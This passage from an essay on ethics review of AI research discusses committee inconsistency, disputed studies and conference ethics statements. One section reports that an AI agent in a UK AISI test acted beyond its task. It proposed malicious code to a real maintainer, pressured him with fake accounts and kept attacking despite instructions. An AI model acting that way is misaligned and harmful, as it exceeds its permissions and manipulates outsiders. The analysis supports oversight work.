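The fourth column, calculated from the decisions, gives the chance that two committees randomly chosen from the group reached the same decision. With only two possible decisions, this figure cannot fall much below 50%, so the committees that reviewed the herbal medicine study disagreed almost as much as they could. Trace and Kolstoe's consistency score measures agreement about reasons. It is the share of a committee's issues that at least half of the committees raised, so a committee that raised only these common issues would score 1. The average scores show that about two thirds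 or more of a typical committee's issues were raised by fewer than half of the committees.

For the herbal medicine study, the 15 committees raised 130 different issues, and only eight came up in more than half of the reviews. The minutes did not make clear why some committees refused the study while others asked for changes. Part of the variety is harmless, since 37 of the issues concerned the information sheet and 11 the consent form, where careful readers notice different things. The committees also could not question the researchers, who might have resolved some doubts immediately. The disagreement over whether to refuse the study is harder to excuse, because it affects whether the research happens.

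Trace and Kolstoe accept that some inconsistency is probably inevitable, and call for research into why it occurs and how much is acceptable. Two committees can weigh the same risk with equal care and reach different conclusions. Participants and researchers can still reasonably complain if a project's approval depends on which committee reviews it.

National guidance does not always help. In the sepsis study, Italy and Israel both had guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently and only some of the willing centres could take part. The 12 British committees did agree on one point, as none objected to using electronic patient records to find eligible babies, assign them to a group and collect the results. The records fed a national database that already had the necessary approvals and gave parents a way to opt out.

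If committees had to judge the downstream harm of AI, they would probably disagree more than they do about consent, which they have debated for decades. They can agree on the use of health data where a national system has already settled most of the questions, but they have no comparable standard for how much weight to give the possibility that an employer will misuse a model for detecting depression. This is a further reason to let reviewers raise such harms without giving them the power to refuse a project, as Stanford's ESR does.

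### An experiment with AI protocols

The interview studies described here include 72 interviews in total, and none of the studies tested whether a committee had judged a protocol well. Records of decisions are more direct evidence but leave out a lot. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* covers 138 applications, mostly reviewed by panels of seven. The records did not identify 51% of the members who took part, so nobody can check whether the panels had the right expertise. Decision letters also cannot show what a committee overlooked.

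An experiment could combine the blind submission used by Gale and colleagues with the planted problems that Grohmann used to test EthicAlly:

1. Researchers write a set of protocols, half of them AI projects and half conventional studies. Some contain a known fault, such as a patient-ranking model tested at only one hospital, and others are sound.
2. They send each protocol to several committees, whose members do not know that it is a test. Someone who plays the applicant answers questions.
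3. They choose at random which committees review the protocols as usual and which have an AI specialist to consult.
4. They record how long each review takes, including members' reading time.
5. Outside experts who do not know which committees had help judge whether each one found the faults and whether it raised needless objections.

If committees found the faults in conventional studies but missed those in AI projects, the problem would be a lack of AI expertise. Better results from committees with a specialist would then justify the cost of providing one. If committees missed many faults in both, AI training alone would not be enough, and the critics' doubts about review in general would gain support.

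This design suits errors that experts can agree on. Experts often have no agreed answer on downstream harm, so the judges could record only whether a committee raised the issue and what it asked the team to change. Researchers would also need to follow real projects for several years, including similar ones exempt from review, to learn whether approval made any difference to the people affected.

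England could test committees' AI expertise with few new arrangements, because the Health Research Authority already runs Shared Ethical Debates a few times a year and could include AI applications in them. Recruiting committees would be harder, since only 27 of the 88 that the Authority approached for the trial of premature babies agreed to take part. Committees that volunteer for a test of their AI expertise are also likely to be the most confident in it.

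## What approval did and did not prevent in disputed studies

Because no one has yet run such an experiment on AI protocols, debates about ethics review often focus on individual studies that caused public disputes. Ethics committees examined some of these studies closely and others hardly at all, so the studies offer different lessons about review.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and some containing negative words from others, then measured the mood of the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Facebook did not ask these users beforehand or tell them afterwards.

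Two researchers at Cornell University worked on the study with a Facebook employee. Cornell's IRB looked only at what the university's own researchers had done. It concluded that they had not interacted with users or had access to users' individual data, so no review was required. Facebook, which had changed the feeds, had no duty under the Common Rule to seek review from any board. As a result, no IRB considered whether the users should have had a choice about taking part.

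The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in June 2014. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the experiment, according to Swissinfo, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting. Facebook at first defended the experiment's importance, but later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way and set up an internal review process for sensitive research. The journal's editors published an expression of concern, explaining that their policy was to follow the Common Rule but that the rule had not applied to Facebook when it collected the data.

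The outcome therefore depended on who ran the experiment. If the Cornell researchers had altered the feeds themselves with a federal grant, the study would have been an intervention with human subjects. The exemption for benign interventions would not have applied, because users had not agreed in advance. An IRB might still have waived consent, since the effect on each person was tiny, but it would have had to discuss whether to exclude teenagers and whether to inform users afterwards.

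### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

In 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor there, tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux. Linux is a free operating system, and developers around the world maintain its core, the kernel. Wu and Lu used invented identities to send the maintainers patches (proposed code changes) that contained deliberate flaws. They said they had made sure none of the flaws entered the code. The maintainers did not know they were part of a study and spent their own time checking the patches.

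Accounts of the ethics review are not entirely consistent. According to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*, the researchers first said that they had not sought prior approval because the project was not "human research". Software security specialist David A. Wheeler (2021) wrote at the time that they had run the experiment before consulting the IRB, which then let it stand. In their own explanation, the researchers said that the IRB had found the project not to be human research and had issued a formal letter of exemption. These are different findings under the Common Rule, because only research with human subjects can be exempt.

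Some computer scientists objected early. A commenter on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, was one of four researchers who had complained the previous November to the chairs of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper. The wider dispute began only the following April, when another Minnesota developer posted a faulty patch that came from an experimental tool. In *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the Slashdot contributor destinyland quotes LWN's finding that kernel developers mistook the patch for a continuation of the experiment.

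Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, banned all contributions from the University of Minnesota. The computer science department then halted the research, according to *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), a post on the community site MetaFilter. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised for the extra work its "inappropriately designed" project had caused. The kernel developers had begun to remove the university's earlier patches but decided to keep most of them. The ban and the removals had affected Minnesota developers who were not involved in the experiment.

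The decisive question was whether the study was about people. Human subjects are people about whom researchers obtain information. The code-checking process that Wu and Lu studied consists of people making decisions, and the experiment worked only if it deceived them, though Wu and Lu could argue that they had learned about the process and nothing about any individual. The Linux Foundation, which supports the system's development, also saw the study as being about people. Its letter, quoted by TechRadar, insisted that kernel developers "are not test subjects". The commenter on LWN added that a study can harm people by wasting their time, even if it doesn't injure them.

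The IRB's decision was consistent with the general view, reported in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, that computer science experiments are not subject to IRB review. The university counselled Lu on his mistakes, but one of its professors was frustrated by the Linux leaders' demands. Much of the remaining disagreement was about the IRB's role.

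If the board had recognised the maintainers as subjects, it would have had to decide whether to waive the requirement for their consent. It could have suggested asking a few senior kernel developers for permission without telling the individual reviewers. But the maintainers had already reviewed the patches by the time the board made its decision, so even a correct decision could only have affected what the researchers did with the results.

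### AI comments on r/changemyview

Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers posted LLM-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 to see how often the comments changed people's minds. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI, but the accounts looked like those of ordinary users, and some comments claimed personal experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports a moderator's complaint that the bots had posed as a black man and as a survivor of sexual assault.

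Swissinfo reports that in April 2024 the researchers presented the plan to the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences as one of four studies, and the only one that used AI bots. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the project as a whole was about whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions. This description does not convey that the bots had invented life stories, although the committee did notice that the bot study differed from the others.

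The university's ethics committee told the researchers that the Reddit experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the committee had asked them to justify the method better, give participants as much information as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, but that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding". Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. When the study became public, they still told critics that it had ethics approval and that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

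The moderators also alleged that the researchers had changed the experiment after the committee saw it, without going back to the committee first. They said the researchers had planned to use arguments based on general values, but then had an LLM guess users' age, gender and political views from their old posts and tailored the comments accordingly. An American team would have needed its IRB's approval for such a change.

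Users learned of the experiment because the researchers told the moderators about it afterward. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The committee first replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the story reached the press, the researchers decided not to publish, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands. The committee announced a stricter review process that would include coordinating with online communities, according to the university's statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

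The committee had identified the main problems a year before the press did, but it lacked the power to make the researchers fix them. If following the forum's rules had been a binding condition, the researchers would have had to label the bots, obtain the moderators' permission or abandon the study. Another Swiss university has a firmer rule. According to the University of Lucerne's *Ethics Board*, a study with participants that is outside the remit of the canton's ethics committee needs approval from the university's own board.

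A less intrusive design also existed. The moderators pointed out to Retraction Watch that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on users. The people who wrote the posts did not consent to this test either, and it cannot show how people react to a bot in a real argument. But it does not involve lying to anyone, and a committee with binding powers could have asked the researchers why it was not enough.

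### An AI agent and a real software maintainer

The Minnesota researchers chose to deceive the maintainers of an open-source project. In July 2026 an AI agent did something similar without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs with seven models, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

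*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the agent proposed a malicious change to a real software project unconnected with the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

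AISI does not appear to have said publicly whether any ethics committee considered the test. Its August account of the causes and lessons covers internet access, monitoring and the design of the test, but does not mention ethics review. AISI's parent ministry has an internal committee set up to review research with human participants, which approved *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. The cybersecurity test formally had no human participants, so its organisers would have had no obvious reason to submit it to that committee.

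AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, although the behaviour had begun on 25 July. It told the software platform GitHub and the people the agents had contacted, and it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it could resume most testing, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and a new approach to designing tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

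The key decision was to give the agents open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough as the models improved. A single approval at the start of the programme would have had the same weakness, and rolling review would have helped only if a new model counted as a reason to reopen the decision.

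A committee would also have needed to ask whether the system *could* reach anyone outside the test, and what would stop it. If a form had asked only whether the system would interact with people, AISI's staff could honestly have answered no.

Instructions to the agent are a weak safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. They added facts to the agent's summary of its own earlier work to make it clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and finally added a section telling it not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. The instruction was in the summary rather than the main instructions, where users would normally put it, so the result may overstate the problem. Even so, a committee that approved such a test on condition that the researchers forbid the agent to contact outsiders would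 be relying on the agent to comply. Requiring the researchers to block the connection would avoid that reliance.

In a further experiment, the team put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Six of the models tried at least once to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task, and Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its attempts. Some newer models did this much less, but they more often identified the scenarios as possible tests, so they may act differently in real use. Before July, AISI's own specialists had not expected anything so severe, but reviewers of future tests now have good reason to treat this behaviour as a foreseeable risk.

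### The AI Scientist and its reviewers

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a study that also tested people who check other people's work. Their system, the AI Scientist, generates a research idea, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. To find out whether its papers could pass peer review, they submitted three to a 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) workshop, whose reviewers assessed 43 papers in all.

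The team had permission from the conference's leadership, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. The reviewers knew that some of the submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers after review, whatever the result, to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such work. One paper scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned.

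The ICLR experiment concealed only the one fact it needed to, and reviewers who disliked the idea had a chance to decline or complain beforehand. In the Linux and Reddit studies, the people deceived did not know an experiment was taking place. The Linux researchers could have done the same as ICLR by agreeing on a test period with senior maintainers and announcing that some patches during it would contain deliberate flaws. Patch reviewers might then have checked more carefully than usual, making the result less realistic, a drawback the ICLR researchers accepted.

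The board does not deserve all the credit for this, because the organisers could have refused the experiment on their own, and the team might have designed it the same way without a board. Yamada and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review. Withdrawing three papers did not reduce that risk, since the study also showed that the method works.

### Three kinds of failure

The four disputed cases failed at different points, and different reforms would have helped.

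| Case | Main failure | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Research outside the definition | A duty on companies to seek review, or a journal that insisted on consent |
| Linux patches | Review that misjudged | An application before the experiment, and a board that recognised the maintainers as subjects |
| r/changemyview | Advice not followed | A committee whose conditions were binding |
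| AISI test | Research outside the definition, as far as is publicly known | A technical limit on whom the agent could reach, reconsidered for each new model |

Research that falls outside the definition is the best argument for widening the remit of committees. China's measures, for instance, start from what a project might do to people and also cover companies. Companies can also set up their own review. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists an ethics programme at Microsoft dating from 2013 and a review committee at Google DeepMind from 2019. Conditions on publication add protection only if they go beyond the rules that researchers already follow. Supporters of such conditions can point out that Facebook's study had to pass through a journal, but the journal's condition was the Common Rule itself, so it had the same gap. AISI needed neither a grant nor a publication to run its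 test.

The AISI case also gives some support to sceptics of prior review. The institute's experts did not foresee the behaviour, and an ethics committee with less technical knowledge probably would not have either. Monitoring during the runs would have caught it earlier. A committee could have insisted on monitoring without predicting what the agent would do, but a competent security team could have done the same.

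The misjudged review in Minnesota supports the case for giving boards better training and specialist advice. It equally supports the critics' warning that a poor decision can be worse than none, because the researchers could cite the IRB's letter in their defence. AI tools might not have helped. In Hey and colleagues' comparison of LLMs with ethicists, whether a study has human subjects at all was one of the two issues that every LLM report missed. The conference also did no better than the board at first, since its reviewers accepted the paper.

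The Reddit experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on researchers' own sense of responsibility. The researchers received an expert warning about seven months before they began, and went ahead without making the recommended changes. Waeiss and colleagues could reply that Stanford's panel, which they present as a model, is backed by a funder's power. But a committee that can enforce a platform's rules on researchers would let a company forbid any study of its own service that it dislikes, including one that might expose wrongdoing. A better rule would make the committee's conditions binding but let the committee approve a breach of a platform's terms when the public interest justifies it.

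The aftermath supports the case for holding researchers responsible after the fact. Maintainers, moderators, journalists and universities imposed most of the consequences, and did so quickly. But they could act only because they knew about the studies. Facebook's users read about the experiment in 2014, more than two years after it took place, and Reddit's users learned about the experiment on them because the researchers chose to disclose it.

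### Why scandals are a poor sample

Disputed studies are not a representative sample of either approved or unapproved research. Applications that an IRB sent back rarely make the news, and neither do plans that researchers dropped because a board would not have allowed them. If committees prevent harm in this way, disputed studies will not show it.

Simple counts of scandals can therefore mislead. Suppose that committees review 10,000 studies in a year, that another 1,000 take place without review, and that three of the reviewed studies and two of the unreviewed ones end in scandal. Most of the scandals then involve approved research, which looks bad for committees, yet an unreviewed study is more than six times as likely to cause one. No one has the real figures, and even those would not be enough to tell whether review prevents scandals, because committees tend to receive the riskier studies.

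Unreviewed research that goes well is just as hard to notice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people set limits on an AI assistant. The researchers, who had no access to an ethics board, received 121 complete submissions, paid each participant $10 for a task of about eleven minutes, recorded no names and obtained informed consent. They also disclosed that nobody had reviewed the study or ruled it exempt. It is a good example of the low-risk work that sceptics would free from prior approval, but it is unlikely to feature in arguments about ethics review because nothing went wrong.

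Other studies may have done harm that no one has noticed. AISI found its incident when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and has since begun searching its past tests for similar behaviour. Few research organisations have records that would allow such a search.

Who is harmed also affects which cases come to light. Kernel maintainers could inspect the patches and ban the university, and Reddit's moderators could publish their complaint on their own forum. A patient whom a biased model ranks too low has no comparable way to discover or publicize the harm.

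## Whether required reflection changes research

Disputed studies are few and unusual, but funders and conferences that require ethical reflection hold records of hundreds of ordinary projects. Researchers have used these records to study whether teams changed their work as a result, and the findings seem to conflict. In Stanford's first survey of ESR participants, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compared AI papers before and after reviewers flagged them for ethical concerns. Only 17% of 446 resubmitted papers included changes to the methods or procedures in question.

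### Stanford's first-year evaluation

The ESR eventually supported all 41 proposals from its first year. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed only the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants, not those of the six large projects, whose teams all had to respond to the panel. Researchers from 23 seed projects replied. Everyone who answered was willing to submit future proposals to the ESR, though about a third would do so only if a funder required it.

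Fifteen of 26 respondents (58%) reported an influence on their design, though five of the 15 chose only "somewhat agree". Because the sample is small, Stanford University's 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the share among similar researchers could plausibly be well under half or as high as three quarters. Some projects must have sent more than one reply to produce 26 answers.

In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects, four named something they had changed. One team studying buildings and well-being made privacy, previously a side issue, its leading research question. Another changed how it worked with local experts. Six researchers were at too early a stage to name a change but expected one, and the other six reported none.

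Bernstein and colleagues have no baseline because they did not measure anyone's attitudes or habits before the ESR. Suppose a team had always meant to test its medical model on several ethnic groups and said so in its ESR statement. Asked about it months later, the lead researcher might honestly credit the statement with the idea. Researchers may also make the opposite error and forget that a panellist first suggested a change.

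Self-selection is the other weakness. A few researchers said they had applied for the grant partly because of the ESR, and people who disliked the idea could seek funding elsewhere. A third of the seed projects did not answer the survey. Respondents may have wanted to please the organisers, who might review their next proposal. To reduce this pressure, the organisers had people from outside the ESR and the funding programme conduct the interviews.

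The evaluation gives a plausible account of how a requirement might work. One engineer said the team feared embarrassment if the panel spotted an obvious harm they had missed, so they spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use their technology. Almost none of the interviewees had been through a structured review of this kind before. But 73% of survey respondents agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, and a team can protect its reputation without reducing harm.

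The panel did not always require teams to respond to its suggestions. One seed project planned to build models that interpret satellite and other remote images for sustainability research. The panel suggested that the team gather data on how people in each area were already being watched, but did not ask for a reply. The evaluation does not show whether the team gathered the data.

### Risks raised and harms avoided

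Bernstein and colleagues also sorted the concerns in the 35 seed proposals and the panel's comments into 14 themes. Researchers most often raised unrepresentative data, which appeared in 18 of their statements. The concern panellists most often added was harm to particular groups, which they raised for 11 projects. Panellists identified a new risk in 26 projects but proposed a way to reduce a risk in only six.

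The ESR has continued this coding. Stanford HAI lists bias for 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse for 61%, worsened inequities for 60%, loss of privacy for 45%, errors by the tool or model for 34%, exclusion of affected communities for 26%, and user mistakes for 23%.

These percentages count the risks that researchers raised in their proposals or panellists raised in their comments, not the harms that anyone avoided. A project adds to the 80% whether the team rebuilt its data set, promised to look into bias, or only mentioned it. The instructions may also have increased the figures, because from the second year they listed the issues that panellists raised most often. The coding is still useful to a funder deciding which experts to recruit for a panel.

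### What authors write when a conference asks

The NeurIPS requirement of 2020 produced the largest collection of impact statements. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The statement in the paper on GPT-3, an early LLM, was 4,337 words long.

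In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements. Nanayakkara assigned the themes, and all three met regularly to check them. The table shows how often the main themes came up as benefits or as harms.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
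| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |

Authors mostly discussed efficiency as a technical merit, often without saying how it would affect people. Nearly two thirds of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but many named only a broad field such as health care. Some authors described no negative effects, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

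Ashurst and colleagues looked for a similar tilt by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This is a crude measure, as they acknowledge, because an author can describe a serious harm without using a synonym of "negative". They also cite a survey in which most authors spent less than two hours on their statement.

The type of employer made little difference to whether authors opted out. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers by university researchers alone, 9% for mixed teams and 7% for company researchers, although the last figure rests on only eight papers. Location mattered somewhat more. Statements averaged 182 words from all-American teams and 135 from Chinese institutions, a difference that may partly reflect the effort of writing in English. The paper's subject mattered most, with authors opting out in a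 quarter of theory papers and 2% of applications papers.

Company researchers may still avoid particular subjects. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one industry author. Of the 13 papers with an ethics statement, two discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 substantive statements at ISMIR 2024, a conference on music information retrieval. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of the topic, which is a reasonable guess because several of the industry papers relied on large music collections. However, the two groups of papers also contain different kinds of research.

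ISMIR gave authors an optional extra page for ethics, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of these statements said only that an IRB had approved the project, and two others did not discuss the project's effects either, so 22% of all the papers discussed possible harm. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, which ask about funding, conflicts of interest and consent. A requirement can get nearly every author to write a statement, but authors tend to address only what the organisers ask about.

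Some statements do even less. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), which collects 1,580 statements from research on language technology, has a category for disclaimers. In one example, the authors state only that they honour the ACL's code of ethics.

### After the statement became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS made the statement optional and introduced its checklist. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of impact in 32.9% of them, compared with about 90% the year before. The two figures come from studies that used different methods, but the drop is too large for that to explain, and it suggests that many authors had written about impact only because they had to.

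Liu and colleagues then coded a random sample of 231 statements. In 14% the authors warned of malicious users, and in 18% they warned against using the work in the wrong setting or for the wrong task. Both warnings concern dangers outside the research itself. The authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26 statements (11%), and in five (2.2%) they had carried one out. One of the five concerned the energy needed to train a large model, which the authors addressed with a more efficient algorithm. They may well have developed it for technical reasons and noticed the environmental benefit later.

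A more precise question can change what authors disclose. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) compares NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that relied on crowd workers. In 2020, 12% disclosed what the workers were paid and 18% discussed IRB review. The 2021 checklist asked about both. Disclosure of pay then rose sharply, but the other disclosures did not increase significantly. At ICLR, whose code of ethics asks for less, disclosures remained rare. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a single year's statements, but it does not show that teams paid workers more.

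### How many papers conferences flag, change and reject

Ethics reviewers can press authors for more than a paragraph. The table collects the published outcomes, which are incomplete because conferences report different things.

| Conference | Papers flagged or reviewed | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 sent to ethics advisers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on condition of changes |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 given ethics reviews | 1 rejected on ethical grounds, several accepted on condition of changes |
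| ICLR 2023 | 190 screened after a flag | No count of ethical rejections |
| ICLR 2022 to 2026 | 2,498 flagged | 1,857 rejected or withdrawn, for any reason |

The number of ethics flags at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The conference grew quickly over the same period, so the rise per paper was smaller. Most rejections of flagged papers have nothing to do with ethics. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected 215 papers that had received ethics reviews, but it rejected only one paper on ethical grounds.

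Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from that year, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding something in 64 of them, usually more discussion or documentation, and removing something in six. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some of the advice each time. One team agreed to a real change of method, replacing a controversial collection of 80 million small images with another data set. But unless acceptance was conditional, NeurIPS did not check that authors had made the changes they promised. Most of the 50 papers were also accepted ones, whose authors had a strong reason to agree.

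### What happens to a flagged paper after rejection

Nishi and colleagues examined what authors do once reviewers can no longer affect the decision. ICLR suits this question because it publishes every submission and review, including those of rejected papers. The team searched 185,194 reviews for ethics flags, then looked for later public versions of the 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change titles and co-authors, so the four researchers read each likely match themselves. They confirmed 446 resubmissions and compared the flagged part of each paper in the two versions.

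In 217 cases they saw no change related to the concern. In another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they described it, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. In the remaining 76 the authors had changed the research or how they handled it, by removing identifying details, obtaining consent or IRB review, restricting access to data or adding safety tests.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics, so authors had little reason to think that the next panel would raise it. Three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview accepted. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Another called the main criticism a matter of presentation,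 although the team had cut the contested part of the paper and recruited 5,000 people to relabel its data.

Not all of the 83% who left the research unchanged ignored a valid concern, because some flags are mistaken and in six of the 25 histories the safeguard already existed. The 17% who changed it may have had other reasons, and without a comparison group of unflagged papers, nobody knows how many authors make such changes anyway. The largest uncertainty concerns the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers that the team could not match to a later version. These would include projects abandoned because of a flag as well as weak papers that their authors gave up on. The study could therefore considerably underestimate the effect of ethics review, as its authors recognise.

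### When computer scientists think about harm

A lack of concern does not explain these results. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at research-intensive universities in North America, nine of whom worked mainly on AI or related subjects. All 20 thought researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so unprompted as a regular part of their work. They did it when a grant application, an IRB form or a conference called for it, and otherwise in chance conversations with colleagues.

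The researchers had several reasons to think someone else would look for possible harms. Some relied on the IRB, which in the United States should not consider long-range effects. Doctoral students assumed their supervisors would have spotted any danger, while some professors assumed students had learned to spot it in ethics courses. Others believed research with good aims was unlikely to do harm, or that a prototype was too far from use to matter. Many also said they lacked a method. One junior professor felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

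Harm that had already appeared had more influence. Eighteen participants had seen their work produce unintended effects, and 13 described how this changed their later decisions. Some adjusted the project or consulted experts, and three ended a project or dropped an idea. A doctoral student changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a project. Another released a language demo, expecting few people to try it, but the public sent it more than a million hostile inputs.

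This suggests that researchers can act on a harm once they see it, and that the hard part is seeing it early. Examples of what went wrong in similar projects, which several participants asked for, might help more than a blank "impact" section. But 20 people recalling their own careers may remember a dramatic event more easily than the many ideas they quietly adjusted. In the study of security researchers, several had dropped plans before anything happened.

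### Why the findings disagree

Each method measures a different part of the process.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Whether researchers value a process and think it influenced them | Whether they would have done the same without it |
| Analysis of statements | Which harms authors mention, and how this differs by field or rule | What they did, and any harm they thought of but left out |
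| Interviews | Why people acted or did not, and which obstacles they met | How common each reason is |
| Comparison of paper versions | Whether the methods or procedures changed | Why they changed, and which projects ended |

Part of the gap between Stanford's 58% and the 17% at ICLR comes from the wording of the question, since "influenced the design" can mean anything from a passing thought to a new research question. Four of the 16 ESR interviewees could name a change, which is the nearest equivalent to a visible one. That 25% is much closer to 17%, though six others were still too early in their projects to say.

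Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. ESR panellists usually comment while a study is still easy to change, whereas an ICLR reviewer comments on a finished study and loses all influence over it if the conference rejects it. If timing is the main cause, funders should review early and conferences should expect little more than better documentation. If the difference comes mostly from flattering survey answers, early review may do no better. The existing studies cannot separate these explanations because they cover different researchers at different stages.

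### A trial that would measure changes in projects

The first of three recommendations that Srikumar and colleagues made to the AI community in 2022 was to study the effects of ethics review. The most direct way to do this would be for a funder to choose AI projects on merit, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would receive its money as usual, one would write an ESR-style statement, and one would write the statement and discuss it with a panel. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the panel discussion has any effect beyond that of writing the statement.

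Every team in the trial would submit a factual plan before learning which group it was in. The plan would describe the team's data, methods, tests and intended releases. Teams would not be asked about harm in the plan, because asking about it is part of what the trial would test. The plans would provide the baseline that the ESR evaluation lacked. Independent experts would read each plan and list the most serious risks it did not address.

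Two or three years later, assessors who did not know which group each project was in would compare each plan with the team's data, code, papers and released models. The main result would be the share of projects in which the team had reduced a listed risk by changing what it did. The assessors would count new paragraphs about risk separately. They would also follow up abandoned projects and ask why they ended, which Nishi and colleagues could not do. They would record the time that teams and panellists had spent, and whether any change had made the research less useful.

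If 10% of teams reduced a listed risk without prompting and a panel raised this to 25%, the trial would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the ESR's usual pace, Stanford would take almost a decade to reach 300 projects. A national funder such as NSF could do it much faster. The funder should keep the most dangerous projects out of the trial and send them all to a panel. It should also assign whole departments to groups where possible, because colleagues will share the panel's advice.

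Conferences could more easily test a rule proposed by Nishi and colleagues, which would require authors who resubmit a paper to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags and explain what they had done about them. ICLR could apply the rule to a randomly chosen half of the flagged papers it rejects and compare the next versions of the two groups. Authors could avoid the rule by submitting elsewhere, so ICLR would need other large conferences to join, and the organisers would have to count the papers that were never resubmitted to any of them.

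## Who answers for harm when responsibility is shared

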